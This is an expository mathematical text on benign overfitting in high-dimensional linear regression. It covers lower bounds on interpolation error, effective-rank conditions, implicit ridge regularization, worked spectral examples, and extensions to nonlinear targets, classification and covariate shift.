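Holzmüller's lower bound on the variance near the peak applies to every interpolator, not only the minimum-norm one. Any interpolator has to reproduce the label noise, which adds at least about σ²n/d to its excess risk. The minimum-norm interpolator can come close to this lower bound, but it predicts well only if the data also vary far more in a few directions than in the rest.

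### The minimum price of an exact fit

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* uses an ideal interpolator to derive how much harm fitting the noise does. This interpolator is defined as the exact fit with the lowest excess risk. Finding it would require knowing the target, so it is only a benchmark.

Let θ be any exact fit, and suppose that Σ is invertible. Write u = Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ*), where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The excess risk is then ‖u‖². An exact fit satisfies Xθ = Xθ* + ε, so X(θ − θ*) = ε, which in terms of u is

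Zu = ε, where Z = XΣ^(−1/2).

The rows of Z are the training inputs after whitening. The shortest solution is u = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ε, by the same formula that gives the minimum-norm fit. Every exact fit therefore has

excess risk ≥ εᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ε.

Averaged over the noise, the right-hand side is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. The diagonal entries of this matrix are the squared lengths of the whitened inputs, which average d, so its n eigenvalues also average d. Positive numbers with a given mean have the smallest average reciprocal when they are all equal, so the expected error from fitting the noise is at least σ²n/d.

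Holzmüller's proof passes through the same whitened matrix, so the slightly stronger bound σ²n/(d + 1 − n) also holds for all interpolators. For Gaussian features, *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* shows that the price of the ideal fit is, with high probability, roughly between σ²n/(√d + 2√n)² and σ²n/(√d − 2√n)². (The printed versions of these bounds contain an extra σ² that their proof does not produce.)

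If d stays at a fixed multiple γ of n, the error added by fitting the noise never falls much below σ²/γ, however many examples there are. It vanishes only if d grows faster than n. With d = n^1.5, for instance, it is about 0.01σ² at n = 10,000. The same rate appears in classification, where *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves a lower bound of order n/d for every linear classifier that fits the training labels exactly.

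With isotropic features, Z equals X, and the minimum-norm fit handles the noise exactly as the ideal fit does. But adding features to reduce the error from fitting the noise also raises the fraction of the squared signal that the fit loses, 1 − n/d. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) finds the same conflict for isotropic data and a broad class of convex penalties. Its lower bound on the test error is the error from fitting the noise plus the error that the best possible estimator would have if there were no noise.

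Unequal variances offer a way out, because the signal can then lie in a few high-variance directions while many low-variance directions absorb the noise.

### The benign overfitting theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out which covariance spectra allow this. Their theorem makes the following assumptions.

- The features and the label have mean zero. There may be infinitely many features, but their variances have a finite sum.
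- The coordinates of x along the eigenvectors of Σ, each divided by its standard deviation, are independent and subgaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian.
- The average label at each input x is xᵀθ*, so the true relationship is linear.
- The noise has variance at least σ² at every input and is also subgaussian, with a scale σ_y.
- If any one eigenvector direction is removed, the training inputs are still linearly independent, so an exact fit exists.

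Gaussian data satisfy all of these assumptions if Σ has more than n nonzero eigenvalues and the noise has constant variance. For other data, independence is the most restrictive assumption.

The theorem splits the spectrum after the k largest eigenvalues and calls on two measures of the tail that remains. Write T_k for the sum of the tail eigenvalues, λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …. The two effective ranks are

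r_k = T_k / λ_{k+1} and R_k = T_k² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both r_k and R_k equal m if the tail has m equal eigenvalues, and both are lower if the m eigenvalues are unequal. For a tail with one eigenvalue of 1 and nine of 0.1, r_k is 1.9 and R_k is about 3.3. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

The split point k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn. The constant b, like c and c₁ below, is greater than 1 and depends only on how heavy the features' tails are. The theorem has three parts.

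- If k* ≥ n/c₁, or if no split point exists, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c.
- If k* < n/c₁, the expected excess risk is at least (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).
- If k* < n/c₁, then for any δ < 1 with ln(1/δ) < n/c, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

c‖θ*‖²λ₁ max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n)} + c ln(1/δ) σ_y² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The noise therefore adds about σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the prediction error. The upper and lower bounds differ only by constants when the noise scale σ_y is comparable to σ. The other term in the upper bound, which covers the bias, is small for every target of a given length if r₀/n is small, that is, if the total variance of the features divided by the largest eigenvalue is small compared with the number of examples.

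The sufficient and necessary conditions match less closely for the bias. For every covariance matrix, Bartlett, Long and colleagues construct a target on which the fit fails with probability at least 1/4 whenever r₀/(n ln(1 + r₀)) exceeds a constant. The known conditions on r₀ therefore differ by a logarithmic factor, and *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) still reports this gap.

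Bartlett, Long and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero as n grows. Isotropic features do not meet this definition. When d is well above n, their split point is k* = 0 and the noise adds only about σ²n/d to the error, but r₀ = d, so r₀/n grows without limit.

More generally, the tail sum λ_{k*+1}r_{k*} cannot exceed the total λ₁r₀. Since r_{k*} ≥ bn, this gives

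λ_{k*+1}/λ₁ ≤ r₀/(bn).

In a benign sequence, the directions that absorb the noise must therefore have vanishingly small variance compared with the largest direction.

### Why the tail acts like a ridge penalty

Split the features at k and write X_top for the columns of the data matrix along the k largest directions and X_tail for the rest. Then XXᵀ = X_topX_topᵀ + X_tailX_tailᵀ. Each entry of the tail matrix X_tailX_tailᵀ is the inner product of two examples' tail features. An example's inner product with itself averages T_k. The inner product of two different examples averages zero, because the many small products cancel. If r_k is well above n, the tail matrix is close to T_k times the identity, and the top parameters of the minimum-norm fit are approximately

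θ̂_top = X_topᵀ(X_topX_topᵀ + T_kI)⁻¹y.

This is ridge regression on the top features with a penalty of T_k. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call the effect "self-induced regularization", to distinguish it from gradient descent's bias towards small-norm solutions. It depends on the data distribution and occurs whether or not the analyst knows about it. The curvature term γ in Liang and Rakhlin's analysis of kernels plays the same role.

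The penalty shrinks the signal. Along a top direction with eigenvalue λᵢ, the squared training features sum to about nλᵢ, so the fit multiplies the true parameter by about

nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + T_k).

Ridge regression misses the training labels by some residuals e, and the tail features have to supply the difference. The formula for the minimum-norm fit gives θ̂_tail = X_tailᵀe/T_k. At a training input, the inner product of the tail features with themselves is about T_k, so the tail adds about that example's own residual and the fit becomes exact. At a new input, the tail adds a sum of n terms in which every inner product is small and has a random sign. The variance of each inner product is the sum of the squared tail eigenvalues, so the average squared contribution is

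‖e‖² Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²/T_k² = ‖e‖²/R_k.

If the top features capture the signal, ‖e‖² is about nσ², which gives the term σ²n/R_k in the theorem. The other term, σ²k/n, is the usual error in estimating k parameters from n examples.

Singular kernels confine the effect of fitted noise to narrow spikes around the training inputs. In high dimensions, the spikes need not be narrow, because a new input's tail features are nearly orthogonal to those of every training example.

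The condition on r_k is also necessary for this mechanism. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin note that if the largest eigenvalue of the tail matrix is reliably within a constant factor of the smallest, then r_k must be at least a constant times n.

### A spectrum with ten large eigenvalues

Suppose that n = 1,000 and that Σ has ten eigenvalues of 1 and 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.001. The tail after the first ten sums to 100, and since its eigenvalues are equal, r₁₀ and R₁₀ are both 100,000. For any smaller k, the tail still contains an eigenvalue of 1, so r_k is at most 110, far below n. The split point k* is therefore 10, provided that the constant b is at most 100.

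Ignoring constant factors, the noise adds about (k*/n + n/R)σ² = (0.01 + 0.01)σ² = 0.02σ² to the excess risk. The implicit ridge penalty is 100, so the fit keeps 1000/1100, or about 0.91, of each of the top ten parameters. If the target depends only on these ten directions, the bias is the square of the missing 0.09, or about 0.8% of the null risk.

The tail parameters have a total squared length of about nσ²/T_k = 10σ², which is not small. But they are spread over 100,000 directions with a variance of 0.001 each, so they add only 0.001 × 10σ² = 0.01σ² to the excess risk.

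If the tail eigenvalues are 0.01 instead, the effective ranks of the tail are the same and the noise still adds about 0.02σ² to the risk. But the tail now sums to 1,000, so the fit keeps only 1000/2000, or half, of each top parameter, and the bias is a quarter of the null risk. Since r₀ is 1,010, only just above n, the unspecified constant b determines whether k* is 0 or 10. This hardly changes the noise term, because n/R₀ is also about 0.02.

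A standard approximation gives more precise numbers. As Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, set it out, the first step is to find the number κ that solves

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n.

Each term is the fraction of the target that the fit keeps along one direction, so the equation is the conservation law from *The Eigenlearning Framework*. For a spectrum like the one above, κ is close to T_k/n. If D is the sum of the squares of these fractions, the noise adds σ²D/(n − D), and the bias is

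Σ λᵢθᵢ*² (κ/(λᵢ + κ))² / (1 − D/n).

The table applies these formulas to five spectra with n = 1,000. The target has squared length 1 and lies in the ten top directions, so the null risk is 1. (In the last row, all directions are alike.)

| Eigenvalues | k*/n + n/R | Added by noise | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1, 100,000 of 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.018σ² | 0.008 |
| 10 of 1, 100,000 of 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.013σ² | 0.25 |
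| 10 of 1, 100,000 of 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.020σ² | 0.000001 |
| 10 of 1, 2,000 of 0.05 | 0.51 | 1.00σ² | 0.005 |
| 100,010 of 1 | 0.01 | 0.010σ² | 0.99 |

The bias depends on the sum of the tail eigenvalues, and the error from fitting the noise depends on the number of tail directions. The first and fourth spectra have the same tail sum, 100, but the fourth spreads it over only 2,000 directions, and its error from noise is more than fifty times as large. The third spectrum has the same tail as the first with every eigenvalue divided by 100, which removes nearly all of the bias and hardly changes the error from noise.

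In the first case, the theorem's general bound on the bias is √(r₀/n), or about 0.33 without its constant factor. This is roughly forty times the actual bias, because the bound must hold for the worst target of a given length.

More data would help only up to a point in this example. With k* = 10 and R = 100,000, the sum k*/n + n/R is smallest at n = 1,000. With 10,000 examples from the same population, the bias nearly disappears, but the noise adds about 0.11σ², six times as much as with 1,000, because there are too few tail directions to absorb the noise in that many labels.

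### Small changes to the tail

Imanov and colleagues show that the error from fitting the noise can change little when the covariance matrix changes greatly, yet be sensitive to very small changes in the matrix. They measure this error by D/n, which is of the same order as k/n + n/R_k, where k is the number of eigenvalues above κ. Changing the covariance in m directions, by any amount, changes D/n by at most 3m/n. With n = 1,000, adding ten directions with a variance of a million each would therefore change D/n by at most 0.03.

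In contrast, suppose that n = 1,000 and that Σ has one eigenvalue of 1 and a million of 0.000001. The noise then adds about 0.002σ². Raising 1,000 of the small eigenvalues to 0.001 changes each by less than a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, but the noise then adds about 0.17σ². There are enough raised directions to absorb much of the noise, but too few to spread it thinly.

Imanov and colleagues prove that this can happen with a relative change in Σ that vanishes as n grows. So an analyst who estimates the covariance accurately by the usual measures may still be unable to tell whether overfitting will be benign.

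### Which spectra are benign?

Bartlett, Long and colleagues apply their conditions to several families of eigenvalues. If the features are infinite in number and their covariance stays fixed as n grows, very few spectra qualify. Among eigenvalues of the form

λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1),

overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1.

If α is greater than 1, the eigenvalues fall too fast to meet the condition. The tail after k sums to about kλ_k/(α − 1), so r_k is only about k/(α − 1) and reaches bn only when k is proportional to n. If there is no logarithmic factor, the approximation above shows that the noise's contribution to the excess risk approaches (α − 1)σ² as n grows. This equals σ² for α = 2, but only a tenth of σ² for α = 1.1. A spectrum that narrowly misses the condition can therefore still produce fairly small errors.

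If α is less than 1, or if α = 1 and β is at most 1, the eigenvalues fall too slowly for their sum to be finite, so r₀ is infinite.

In the benign case, r_k is of order k ln k and R_k is of order k ln² k. The split point k* is then of order n/ln n, and both k*/n and n/R_{k*} shrink only as 1/ln n, which is 0.14 for a thousand examples and 0.07 for a million. Halving the bound requires squaring the sample size. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) obtains the same effective ranks for the Euclidean norm and also proves only a logarithmic rate.

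Overfitting is benign for a wider range of spectra if the spectrum may change with n. With λ_k = k^(−(1+α_n)), it is benign if α_n goes to zero but more slowly than 1/n. Fitting the noise adds error on the order of α_nσ², and r₀/n is about 1/(α_n n). For 10,000 examples and α_n = 0.01, both are around 0.01, ignoring constants.

The conditions are much easier to meet in a finite dimension d that grows faster than n. Slowly decaying eigenvalues are then acceptable, since a finite number of them always has a finite sum. If λ_k = k^(−α) for k up to d, with α between 0 and 1, overfitting is benign as long as d grows faster than n and more slowly than n^(1/(1−α)). For α = 1/2, d can grow at any rate between n and n².

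Fast decay is also acceptable if all the features contain a little independent variation. Suppose that λ_k is about exp(−k/τ) + ε_n for k up to d. The exponential part might describe a signal with few important directions, and ε_n the variance of small measurement errors in the features. Overfitting is benign if three conditions hold:

- d/n goes to infinity, so there are enough directions to absorb the noise.
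- ε_n d/n goes to zero, so the implicit ridge penalty does not shrink the signal.
- ln(n/(ε_n d))/n goes to zero, so ε_n is not exponentially small.

The last condition comes from the split point, which is about τ ln(n/(ε_n d)). With τ = 10, n = 1,000, d = 100,000 and ε_n = 0.001, this is about 23. With ε_n = 10⁻⁵⁰ it would be about 1,100, which is more than n. With a floor this low, the fit would absorb noise in the exponentially decaying directions, which are too uneven to spread it out.

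Bartlett, Long and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is unusual in infinite dimensions and more typical when the dimension is finite but very large and the eigenvalues are constant or decay slowly. But the finite-dimensional result applies to a sequence of different problems, each with more features than the last. It does not guarantee that collecting more data from one population will improve predictions, because the sample size n would then approach the number of features d.

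The theorem does not cover most kernels on a few inputs, because their features are not independent. Its condition on the decay rate is still consistent with the behaviour of the Laplace kernel, whose eigenvalues fall roughly as k^(−(1+1/q)) for inputs with q coordinates. This decay is too fast for benign overfitting in any fixed dimension, but the exponent approaches 1 as q grows.

### How the proof works

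The proof relies on the explicit formula for the minimum-norm fit. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) points out that most other norms have no such formula, so proofs for them need different techniques.

Let zᵢ be the vector of the n training inputs' coordinates along eigenvector i, each divided by √λᵢ, and let A = XXᵀ. Then A is the sum of λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ over all directions, and the variance becomes a sum with one term for each direction:

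variance = σ² Σ λᵢ² zᵢᵀA⁻²zᵢ.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues bound these terms as follows.

1. **The tail matrix.** Let A_k be the part of A that comes from directions after k. For any fixed unit vector v, vᵀA_kv is a sum of independent terms λᵢ(vᵀzᵢ)² with mean T_k, so it is unlikely to be far from T_k. Checking at most 9ⁿ well-spaced vectors is enough to control every v at once. The price of checking so many is a possible deviation of order nλ_{k+1} + √(n Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²), which is small compared with T_k when r_k ≥ bn and b is large. All the eigenvalues of A_k are then within a constant factor of T_k.
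2. **Tail directions.** Adding the top directions to A_k can only increase its eigenvalues, so those of A⁻² are at most of order 1/T_k². The squared length of zᵢ is about n. Each tail direction therefore contributes at most about nλᵢ²/T_k², and together they contribute n/R_k.
3. **Top directions.** Here zᵢ has a large effect on A itself. Let B be A without direction i. A standard formula for the inverse of such a sum turns the term into λᵢ²zᵢᵀB⁻²zᵢ/(1 + λᵢzᵢᵀB⁻¹zᵢ)². Dropping the 1 from the denominator makes the term larger and cancels λᵢ, which leaves zᵢᵀB⁻²zᵢ/(zᵢᵀB⁻¹zᵢ)². The numerator is at most of order n/T_k² and the denominator is at least of order n²/T_k², so each top direction contributes at most about 1/n, however large its eigenvalue.
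4. **The lower bound.** With high probability, each direction contributes at least a constant times the smaller of 1/n and nλᵢ²/T_k². These are equal when λᵢ = T_k/n, and up to constants this is where k* splits the spectrum. No other split could give a smaller total. If r_k stays below bn for every k up to a fixed fraction of n, each of those directions contributes at least about 1/n, so the variance stays above a constant times σ².

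Very large eigenvalues do no harm because two effects cancel in step 3. A parameter error along a high-variance direction adds more to the prediction error, but the data also determine the parameter more precisely along that direction.

For the bias, recall that it equals θ*ᵀΠΣΠθ*, where Π projects onto the null space of X. Since XΠ = 0, subtracting XᵀX/n from Σ in this expression changes nothing. The bias is therefore at most

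‖θ*‖² ‖Σ − XᵀX/n‖,

where the second factor is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the error in the sample covariance matrix. A known result shows that this error is, with high probability, of order λ₁ max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n}, which leads to the condition on r₀. If the sample covariance is accurate, the training inputs vary very little in their own null space only when the population does too, so whatever part of the target lies there hardly affects predictions.

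The proof that some condition on r₀ is necessary uses a counting argument. If r₀ is much larger than n ln n, we can group the directions into more than n ln n blocks, each with a total variance of at least λ₁. Targets that give every direction in a block the same parameter then form a large set of clearly different functions. This set is too large for us to distinguish all its functions using n labels rounded to a suitable precision.

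Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, removed the assumption of independent coordinates. They require subgaussian inputs and a tail matrix whose largest eigenvalue is within a constant factor of its smallest, conditions that some polynomial kernels meet. They also replaced the worst-case bound on the bias with one that depends on where the target lies. For ridge regression with an explicit penalty λ ≥ 0, their bound on the variance is a constant times

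σ²[k/n + n Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²/(λ + T_k)²],

apart from a factor that sets the probability. The explicit penalty simply adds to the implicit one. In the first worked example, λ = 100 would double the total penalty to 200. This would reduce the tail's share of the noise cost from 0.01σ² to 0.0025σ², while the fraction of each top parameter that the fit keeps would fall from 0.91 to 0.83.

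## Does benign overfitting remove the need for prior assumptions?

The error from fitting noise depends on the covariance spectrum, which an analyst can study without labels. How much of the target the fit recovers also depends on the directions in which the target lies, which the analyst cannot learn from the inputs alone. Even when overfitting is harmless, the analyst has to assume that the target lies mostly in the directions in which the data vary most.

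### Two targets under one spectrum

Tsigler and Bartlett express this dependence in their bound on the bias. For data that meet their conditions and a suitable split point k, the bias is at most a constant times

Σ_{i>k} λᵢθᵢ*² + (T_k/n)² Σ_{i≤k} θᵢ*²/λᵢ,

where θᵢ* is the target's parameter along direction i and T_k is the sum of the tail eigenvalues.

The first sum is the null risk of the part of the target in the tail. The fit loses almost all of this part, because the tail features of a new input are nearly orthogonal to those of every training example. The second sum comes from the implicit ridge penalty T_k, which shrinks each top parameter by a fraction of about T_k/(nλᵢ) when that fraction is small. Each term of this sum is the square of that fraction times λᵢθᵢ*².

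The table compares three targets, using the same approximation as before with 1,000 training examples. The spectrum is the earlier one with ten eigenvalues of 1 and 100,000 of 0.001, so the tail sums to 100.

| Where the target lies | Squared length | Null risk | Bias | Share of null risk lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten directions | 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| Tail | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
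| Tail | 1,000 | 1 | 0.998 | 99.8% |

The first two targets have equal length, and the tail target has the smaller bias only because it hardly affects the labels. The 2020 theorem can guarantee a small bias for every target of a given length because some of those targets, like the tail target, leave almost nothing to learn. The third target affects the labels as much as the first, but the fit recovers almost none of it. The noise adds about 0.018σ² in all three cases.

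Tsigler and Bartlett illustrate the same point with cosines. They sample cos(3x) at 60 points between 0 and π, add noise with standard deviation 0.4, and fit the data with the 2,000 features cos(x), cos(2x), ..., cos(2000x). When all the features have equal weight, the fit passes through every point but is close to zero everywhere else. Dividing the m-th feature by m lets the fit follow the curve and absorb the noise at high frequencies. As with the weighted sinusoids earlier, this works only because the target has a low frequency.

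The label "benign overfitting" overstates how harmless the weighted fit is. With these weights, the squared norm is proportional to the integral of the squared slope, so the fit roughly joins neighbouring points with straight lines. As in the one-dimensional examples above, this adds an error of about two thirds of the noise variance, however many points there are. Here that error is about 0.11, compared with a null risk of 0.5.

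### Exact conditions for a given target

Tsigler and Bartlett prove a matching lower bound only on average over targets whose parameters have random signs, which leaves open whether the error could be lower for some particular target. Lecué and Shang (2022), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, settle this for Gaussian features and noise when the split point k* is below a fixed fraction of n. They show that the excess risk for every target is then, up to constant factors, the largest of four quantities. Two are the noise terms of the 2020 theorem, σ²k*/n and σ²n/R_{k*}. The other two are the tail and shrinkage terms in Tsigler and Bartlett's bound on the bias, with the split at k*.

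With fixed noise, overfitting is benign for a given covariance and target if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and the last two quantities all go to zero, and each of these conditions is also necessary. Lecué and Shang call them "almost" necessary and sufficient because their upper bound holds with high probability, while their lower bound is on the average risk.

They also require nλ₁ ≥ T_{k*}. If k* is at least 1, its definition already guarantees this up to a constant factor, so the requirement mainly excludes spectra for which k* = 0, such as isotropic features with d much larger than n. When k* = 0, every direction belongs to the tail, and the fit predicts almost zero.

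*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) later restates the shrinkage condition for the Euclidean norm less exactly, as ‖θ*_top‖²T_{k*}/n → 0, and describes the full set of conditions as necessary and sufficient. This version of the shrinkage condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the target has length 1 and lies along a single top direction, whose eigenvalue λ₁ grows with n while T_{k*}/n stays at 1. Then ‖θ*_top‖²T_{k*}/n stays at 1, but the loss from shrinkage is about 1/λ₁, which goes to zero.

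The results do not require Gaussian data. Lecué and Shang prove the same upper bound for features with much heavier tails, as long as the features' coordinates are independent and symmetric before Σ mixes and scales them. They assume bounds on about ln n moments of the features and slightly more than four moments of the noise. The conditions on the target are unchanged.

The upper bound in Lecué and Shang's proof holds for many ways of dividing the directions into a group for learning and a group for absorbing noise. Their lower bound shows that the best division always puts the top k* directions in the first group and the rest in the second, whatever the target. Minimum-norm interpolation therefore doesn't adapt the division to the target, so it does no feature learning. Lecué and Shang conclude that some earlier step has to supply features in which the target and the covariance are well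 aligned. For a fixed set of features, rescaling them is one such step, and it amounts to choosing a prior.

The comparison also matters, because an interpolator can do almost as well as the best-tuned ridge regression when neither learns anything. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Simon and colleagues, 2023) defines the cost of overfitting, for any target, as the interpolator's test error divided by that of the best-tuned ridge regression. For the third target in the table with σ² = 1, the interpolator's test error is about 2.02. Predicting zero gives 2, and ridge regression can hardly improve on that, so the cost of overfitting is about 1.01 even though the interpolator's fit is useless.

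### When the true relationship is not linear

So far we have assumed that the average label is a linear function of the features. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, drops this assumption and finds that the minimum-norm fit generally converges to the wrong linear predictor, even when the spectrum is ideal.

The reason is clearest if the tail features of different training examples are exactly orthogonal. Let v be the parameters on the top features. Example i then has a residual eᵢ, which the tail parameters must supply, and the shortest tail vector that supplies every residual has squared length Σ eᵢ²/ℓᵢ², where ℓᵢ is the length of example i's tail features. The minimum-norm fit therefore chooses v to minimise

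‖v‖² + Σ eᵢ²/ℓᵢ².

As n grows, the first term becomes negligible and v approaches a weighted least-squares solution. Examples with long tails get less weight, because a small change in the tail parameters can correct a large residual there. Every weighting leads to the same θ* if the true relationship is linear in the top features, but if it is curved, the linear fit depends on the weights.

Shamir's construction exploits this. The first feature x₁ is uniform between −a and a, and the label is exactly exp(x₁), with no noise. The other features are independent Gaussians, scaled for each example so that their total squared length is about exp(x₁). They have no correlation with the label, so the best linear predictor uses only x₁. For a = 1, its weight is 3/e, or about 1.10. But the weight in the minimum-norm fit tends to

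E[x₁y/y] / E[x₁²/y] = E[x₁] / E[x₁² exp(−x₁)] = 0.

The table adds two variations on the construction with the same labels.

| Squared length of the tail features | Limiting weight on x₁ | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every example | 1.10 | 0 |
| exp(x₁), as in Shamir's construction | 0 | 0.406 |
| exp(−x₁) | 2.22 | 0.413 |

The fit ends up predicting zero in Shamir's case. In the last row, the weight is twice its correct value and the fit is slightly worse than predicting zero.

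The first row limits the conclusion, because a curved relationship does no harm here if the tail features have about the same length in every example, which is typical when they are numerous and independent. The failure occurs only when the relationship is curved and the tail lengths vary with the top features. Shamir is right that real relationships are rarely exactly linear, and the second condition also seems common. For example, images with different contrast would have tails of different lengths.

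Tsigler and Bartlett's theorem does not cover the construction, although the construction's tail matrix meets their main condition. They describe the problem as noise that depends on the data, because the gap between exp(x₁) and a straight line is a function of x₁.

Fitting the labels exactly also discards information about which kind of error matters. An exact fit has zero squared error on the training data, zero absolute error, and zero error by any other measure that is zero only for a perfect prediction. The minimum-norm solution is therefore the same for all these measures, although their best predictors differ. For example, suppose the label is 1 plus skewed noise with mean 0 and median −0.31, and the model has a constant top feature. The fit tends to predict 1, which is best for squared error, but the best prediction for absolute error is the label's median, 0.69.

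Shamir finds a similar problem when the model passes its weighted sum through a nonlinear function before predicting. One such function, similar to those in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and halves negative ones. To fit the labels exactly, the weighted sum must equal the label when the label is positive and twice the label when it is negative. If the true output is always zero and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the weighted sums are 1 and −2, which average −0.5. With a constant top feature, the function halves this average, and the model predicts −0.25 instead of 0. Shamir proves that for every nonlinear function of this kind, some noise distribution with mean zero causes such a bias.

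### Why classification is more forgiving

In classification with labels of +1 and −1, only the sign of xᵀθ̂ matters. Common training methods then approach the direction of the max-margin predictor, the shortest θ for which yᵢxᵢᵀθ is at least 1 on every training example. If the tails are orthogonal, an example that the top features already classify with this margin needs nothing from the tail. Otherwise the tail has to make up the shortfall. Shamir shows that, in the limit, the top parameters v minimise the average of

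max(0, 1 − y·x_topᵀv)² / ℓ²,

where ℓ is again the length of an example's tail features. The unequal weights are still there, but they do less damage. They can change the size of the predictions considerably without changing many signs.

Shamir proves that if a linear rule separates the classes before some labels are flipped, then for almost any distribution of the top features, some positive rate of flipping does no harm in the limit. For certain mixtures of symmetric distributions, any rate below one half is harmless. There are exceptions, because minimising this squared shortfall does not always minimise the number of mistakes.

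Classification also tolerates heavy shrinkage. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, identified a regime in which the minimum-norm fit classifies almost perfectly but fails at regression. The case of a single top direction shows why. If T and R are the tail's sum and effective rank, the earlier formulas imply that the fit multiplies the signal along this direction by about nλ₁/(nλ₁ + T), and that the tail adds a random error with a standard deviation of about √(n/R) to each prediction. Regression needs the multiplier to be close to 1, so T must be well below nλ₁. Classification only needs the shrunken signal to exceed the random error, so T only has to be well below λ₁√(nR), which is a much higher limit when R is much larger than n.

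For example, suppose n = 1,000 and Σ has one eigenvalue of 1 and ten million of 0.0009. The tail sums to 9,000, so the fit shrinks the top parameter to a tenth of its true value. If the label is the top feature x₁, the fit's risk is 81% of the null risk. If the label is the sign of x₁, the minimum-norm fit to the values +1 and −1 gives x₁ a weight of about 0.08, and the random error in the prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.009. The predicted sign is wrong only when x₁ is close to zero, which happens for about 3.7% of new inputs. Flipping 10% of the training labels raises this to about 4.8%.

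Accuracy still depends on which features determine the class. If the sign of a single tail feature determines it, the same fit is wrong about 49.7% of the time.

Good classification is also weak evidence of good regression on the same target. *Task Shift* (2025) studies when a minimum-norm fit to noiseless class labels also predicts the underlying number xᵀθ*. Multiplying θ* by any positive constant leaves every class label unchanged, so the labels do not determine its length. Even a fit with exactly the right direction needs some further adjustment or information to set its scale. *Task Shift* therefore considers fits that are processed further after training.

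### The best interpolator for a known prior

An interpolator that uses prior knowledge can do better than the minimum-norm fit. In *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021) look for the best exact fit that depends linearly on the labels. This fit may use the covariance of the features, the prior covariance of the target and the signal-to-noise ratio, but not the target or the noise themselves. They identify a regime in which the minimum-norm interpolator does arbitrarily worse than this fit.

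We can derive such an interpolator from the posterior mean. Let m be the posterior mean of θ* under a Gaussian prior with noisy labels. Given the data, the expected excess risk of any parameter vector θ is (θ − m)ᵀΣ(θ − m) plus a constant. If Σ is invertible, the exact fit that minimises this is

θ̂ = m + Σ⁻¹Xᵀ(XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xm).

It starts from the best estimate that need not interpolate and then fits the residuals in the way that changes predictions least.

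Under the parameter-norm prior, m is the ridge estimate. The minimum-norm fit can then be written in almost the same form:

θ̂ = m + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xm).

The minimum-norm and optimal interpolators each add a correction to the same ridge estimate. The minimum-norm interpolator uses the correction with the smallest parameter norm, while the optimal one uses the correction that adds the least prediction error. So if the labels are noisy and the fit must be exact, an analyst should not choose the minimum-norm fit, even if their parameter-norm prior is exactly right.

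The minimum-norm interpolator can add far more error from fitting noise than the optimal interpolator. In the spectrum from Imanov and colleagues discussed earlier, with n = 1,000 and a million directions, a thousand slightly raised eigenvalues increase the minimum-norm interpolator's error from fitting noise to about 0.17σ². If the signal is very weak, m is close to zero and the optimal interpolator adds only about σ²n/d, or 0.001σ². As n grows in the corresponding sequence of problems, the minimum-norm error stays near 0.17σ², while the optimal interpolator's error goes to zero.

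Knowing the prior can matter even more than knowing the covariance. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with 100,000 isotropic features, the noise variance σ² is 0.01, and the prior puts the entire signal, with squared norm 1, on ten known features. The minimum-norm fit has an excess risk of about 0.99. The optimal interpolator estimates the ten coefficients and spreads the remaining noise across the other features, which reduces the excess risk to about 0.0002.

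These comparisons assume the analyst knows the relevant covariances. Oravkin and Rebeschini report numerical experiments in which interpolators that use only the training data achieve the optimum, but these experiments use an isotropic prior, which favours no direction in parameter space. Data on the inputs can help an analyst estimate Σ but contain no information about which features the target uses.

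### New inputs that differ from the training inputs

The theorems also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Suppose instead that their covariance is Σ̃, with variances λ̃ᵢ along the original directions, while the target stays the same. This is covariate shift. The fitted parameters do not change, but their errors now have different weights:

excess risk = (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ̃(θ̂ − θ*).

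In the example with ten eigenvalues of 1 and 100,000 of 0.001, the tail parameters that absorbed the noise were harmless only because the inputs varied so little in those directions. The table shows what happens if only the tail variance of the new inputs changes.

| Tail variance of new inputs | Error from noise in the tail | Loss on a tail target of squared length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
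| 0.001, as in training | 0.01σ² | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.1σ² | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | σ² | 0.1 |

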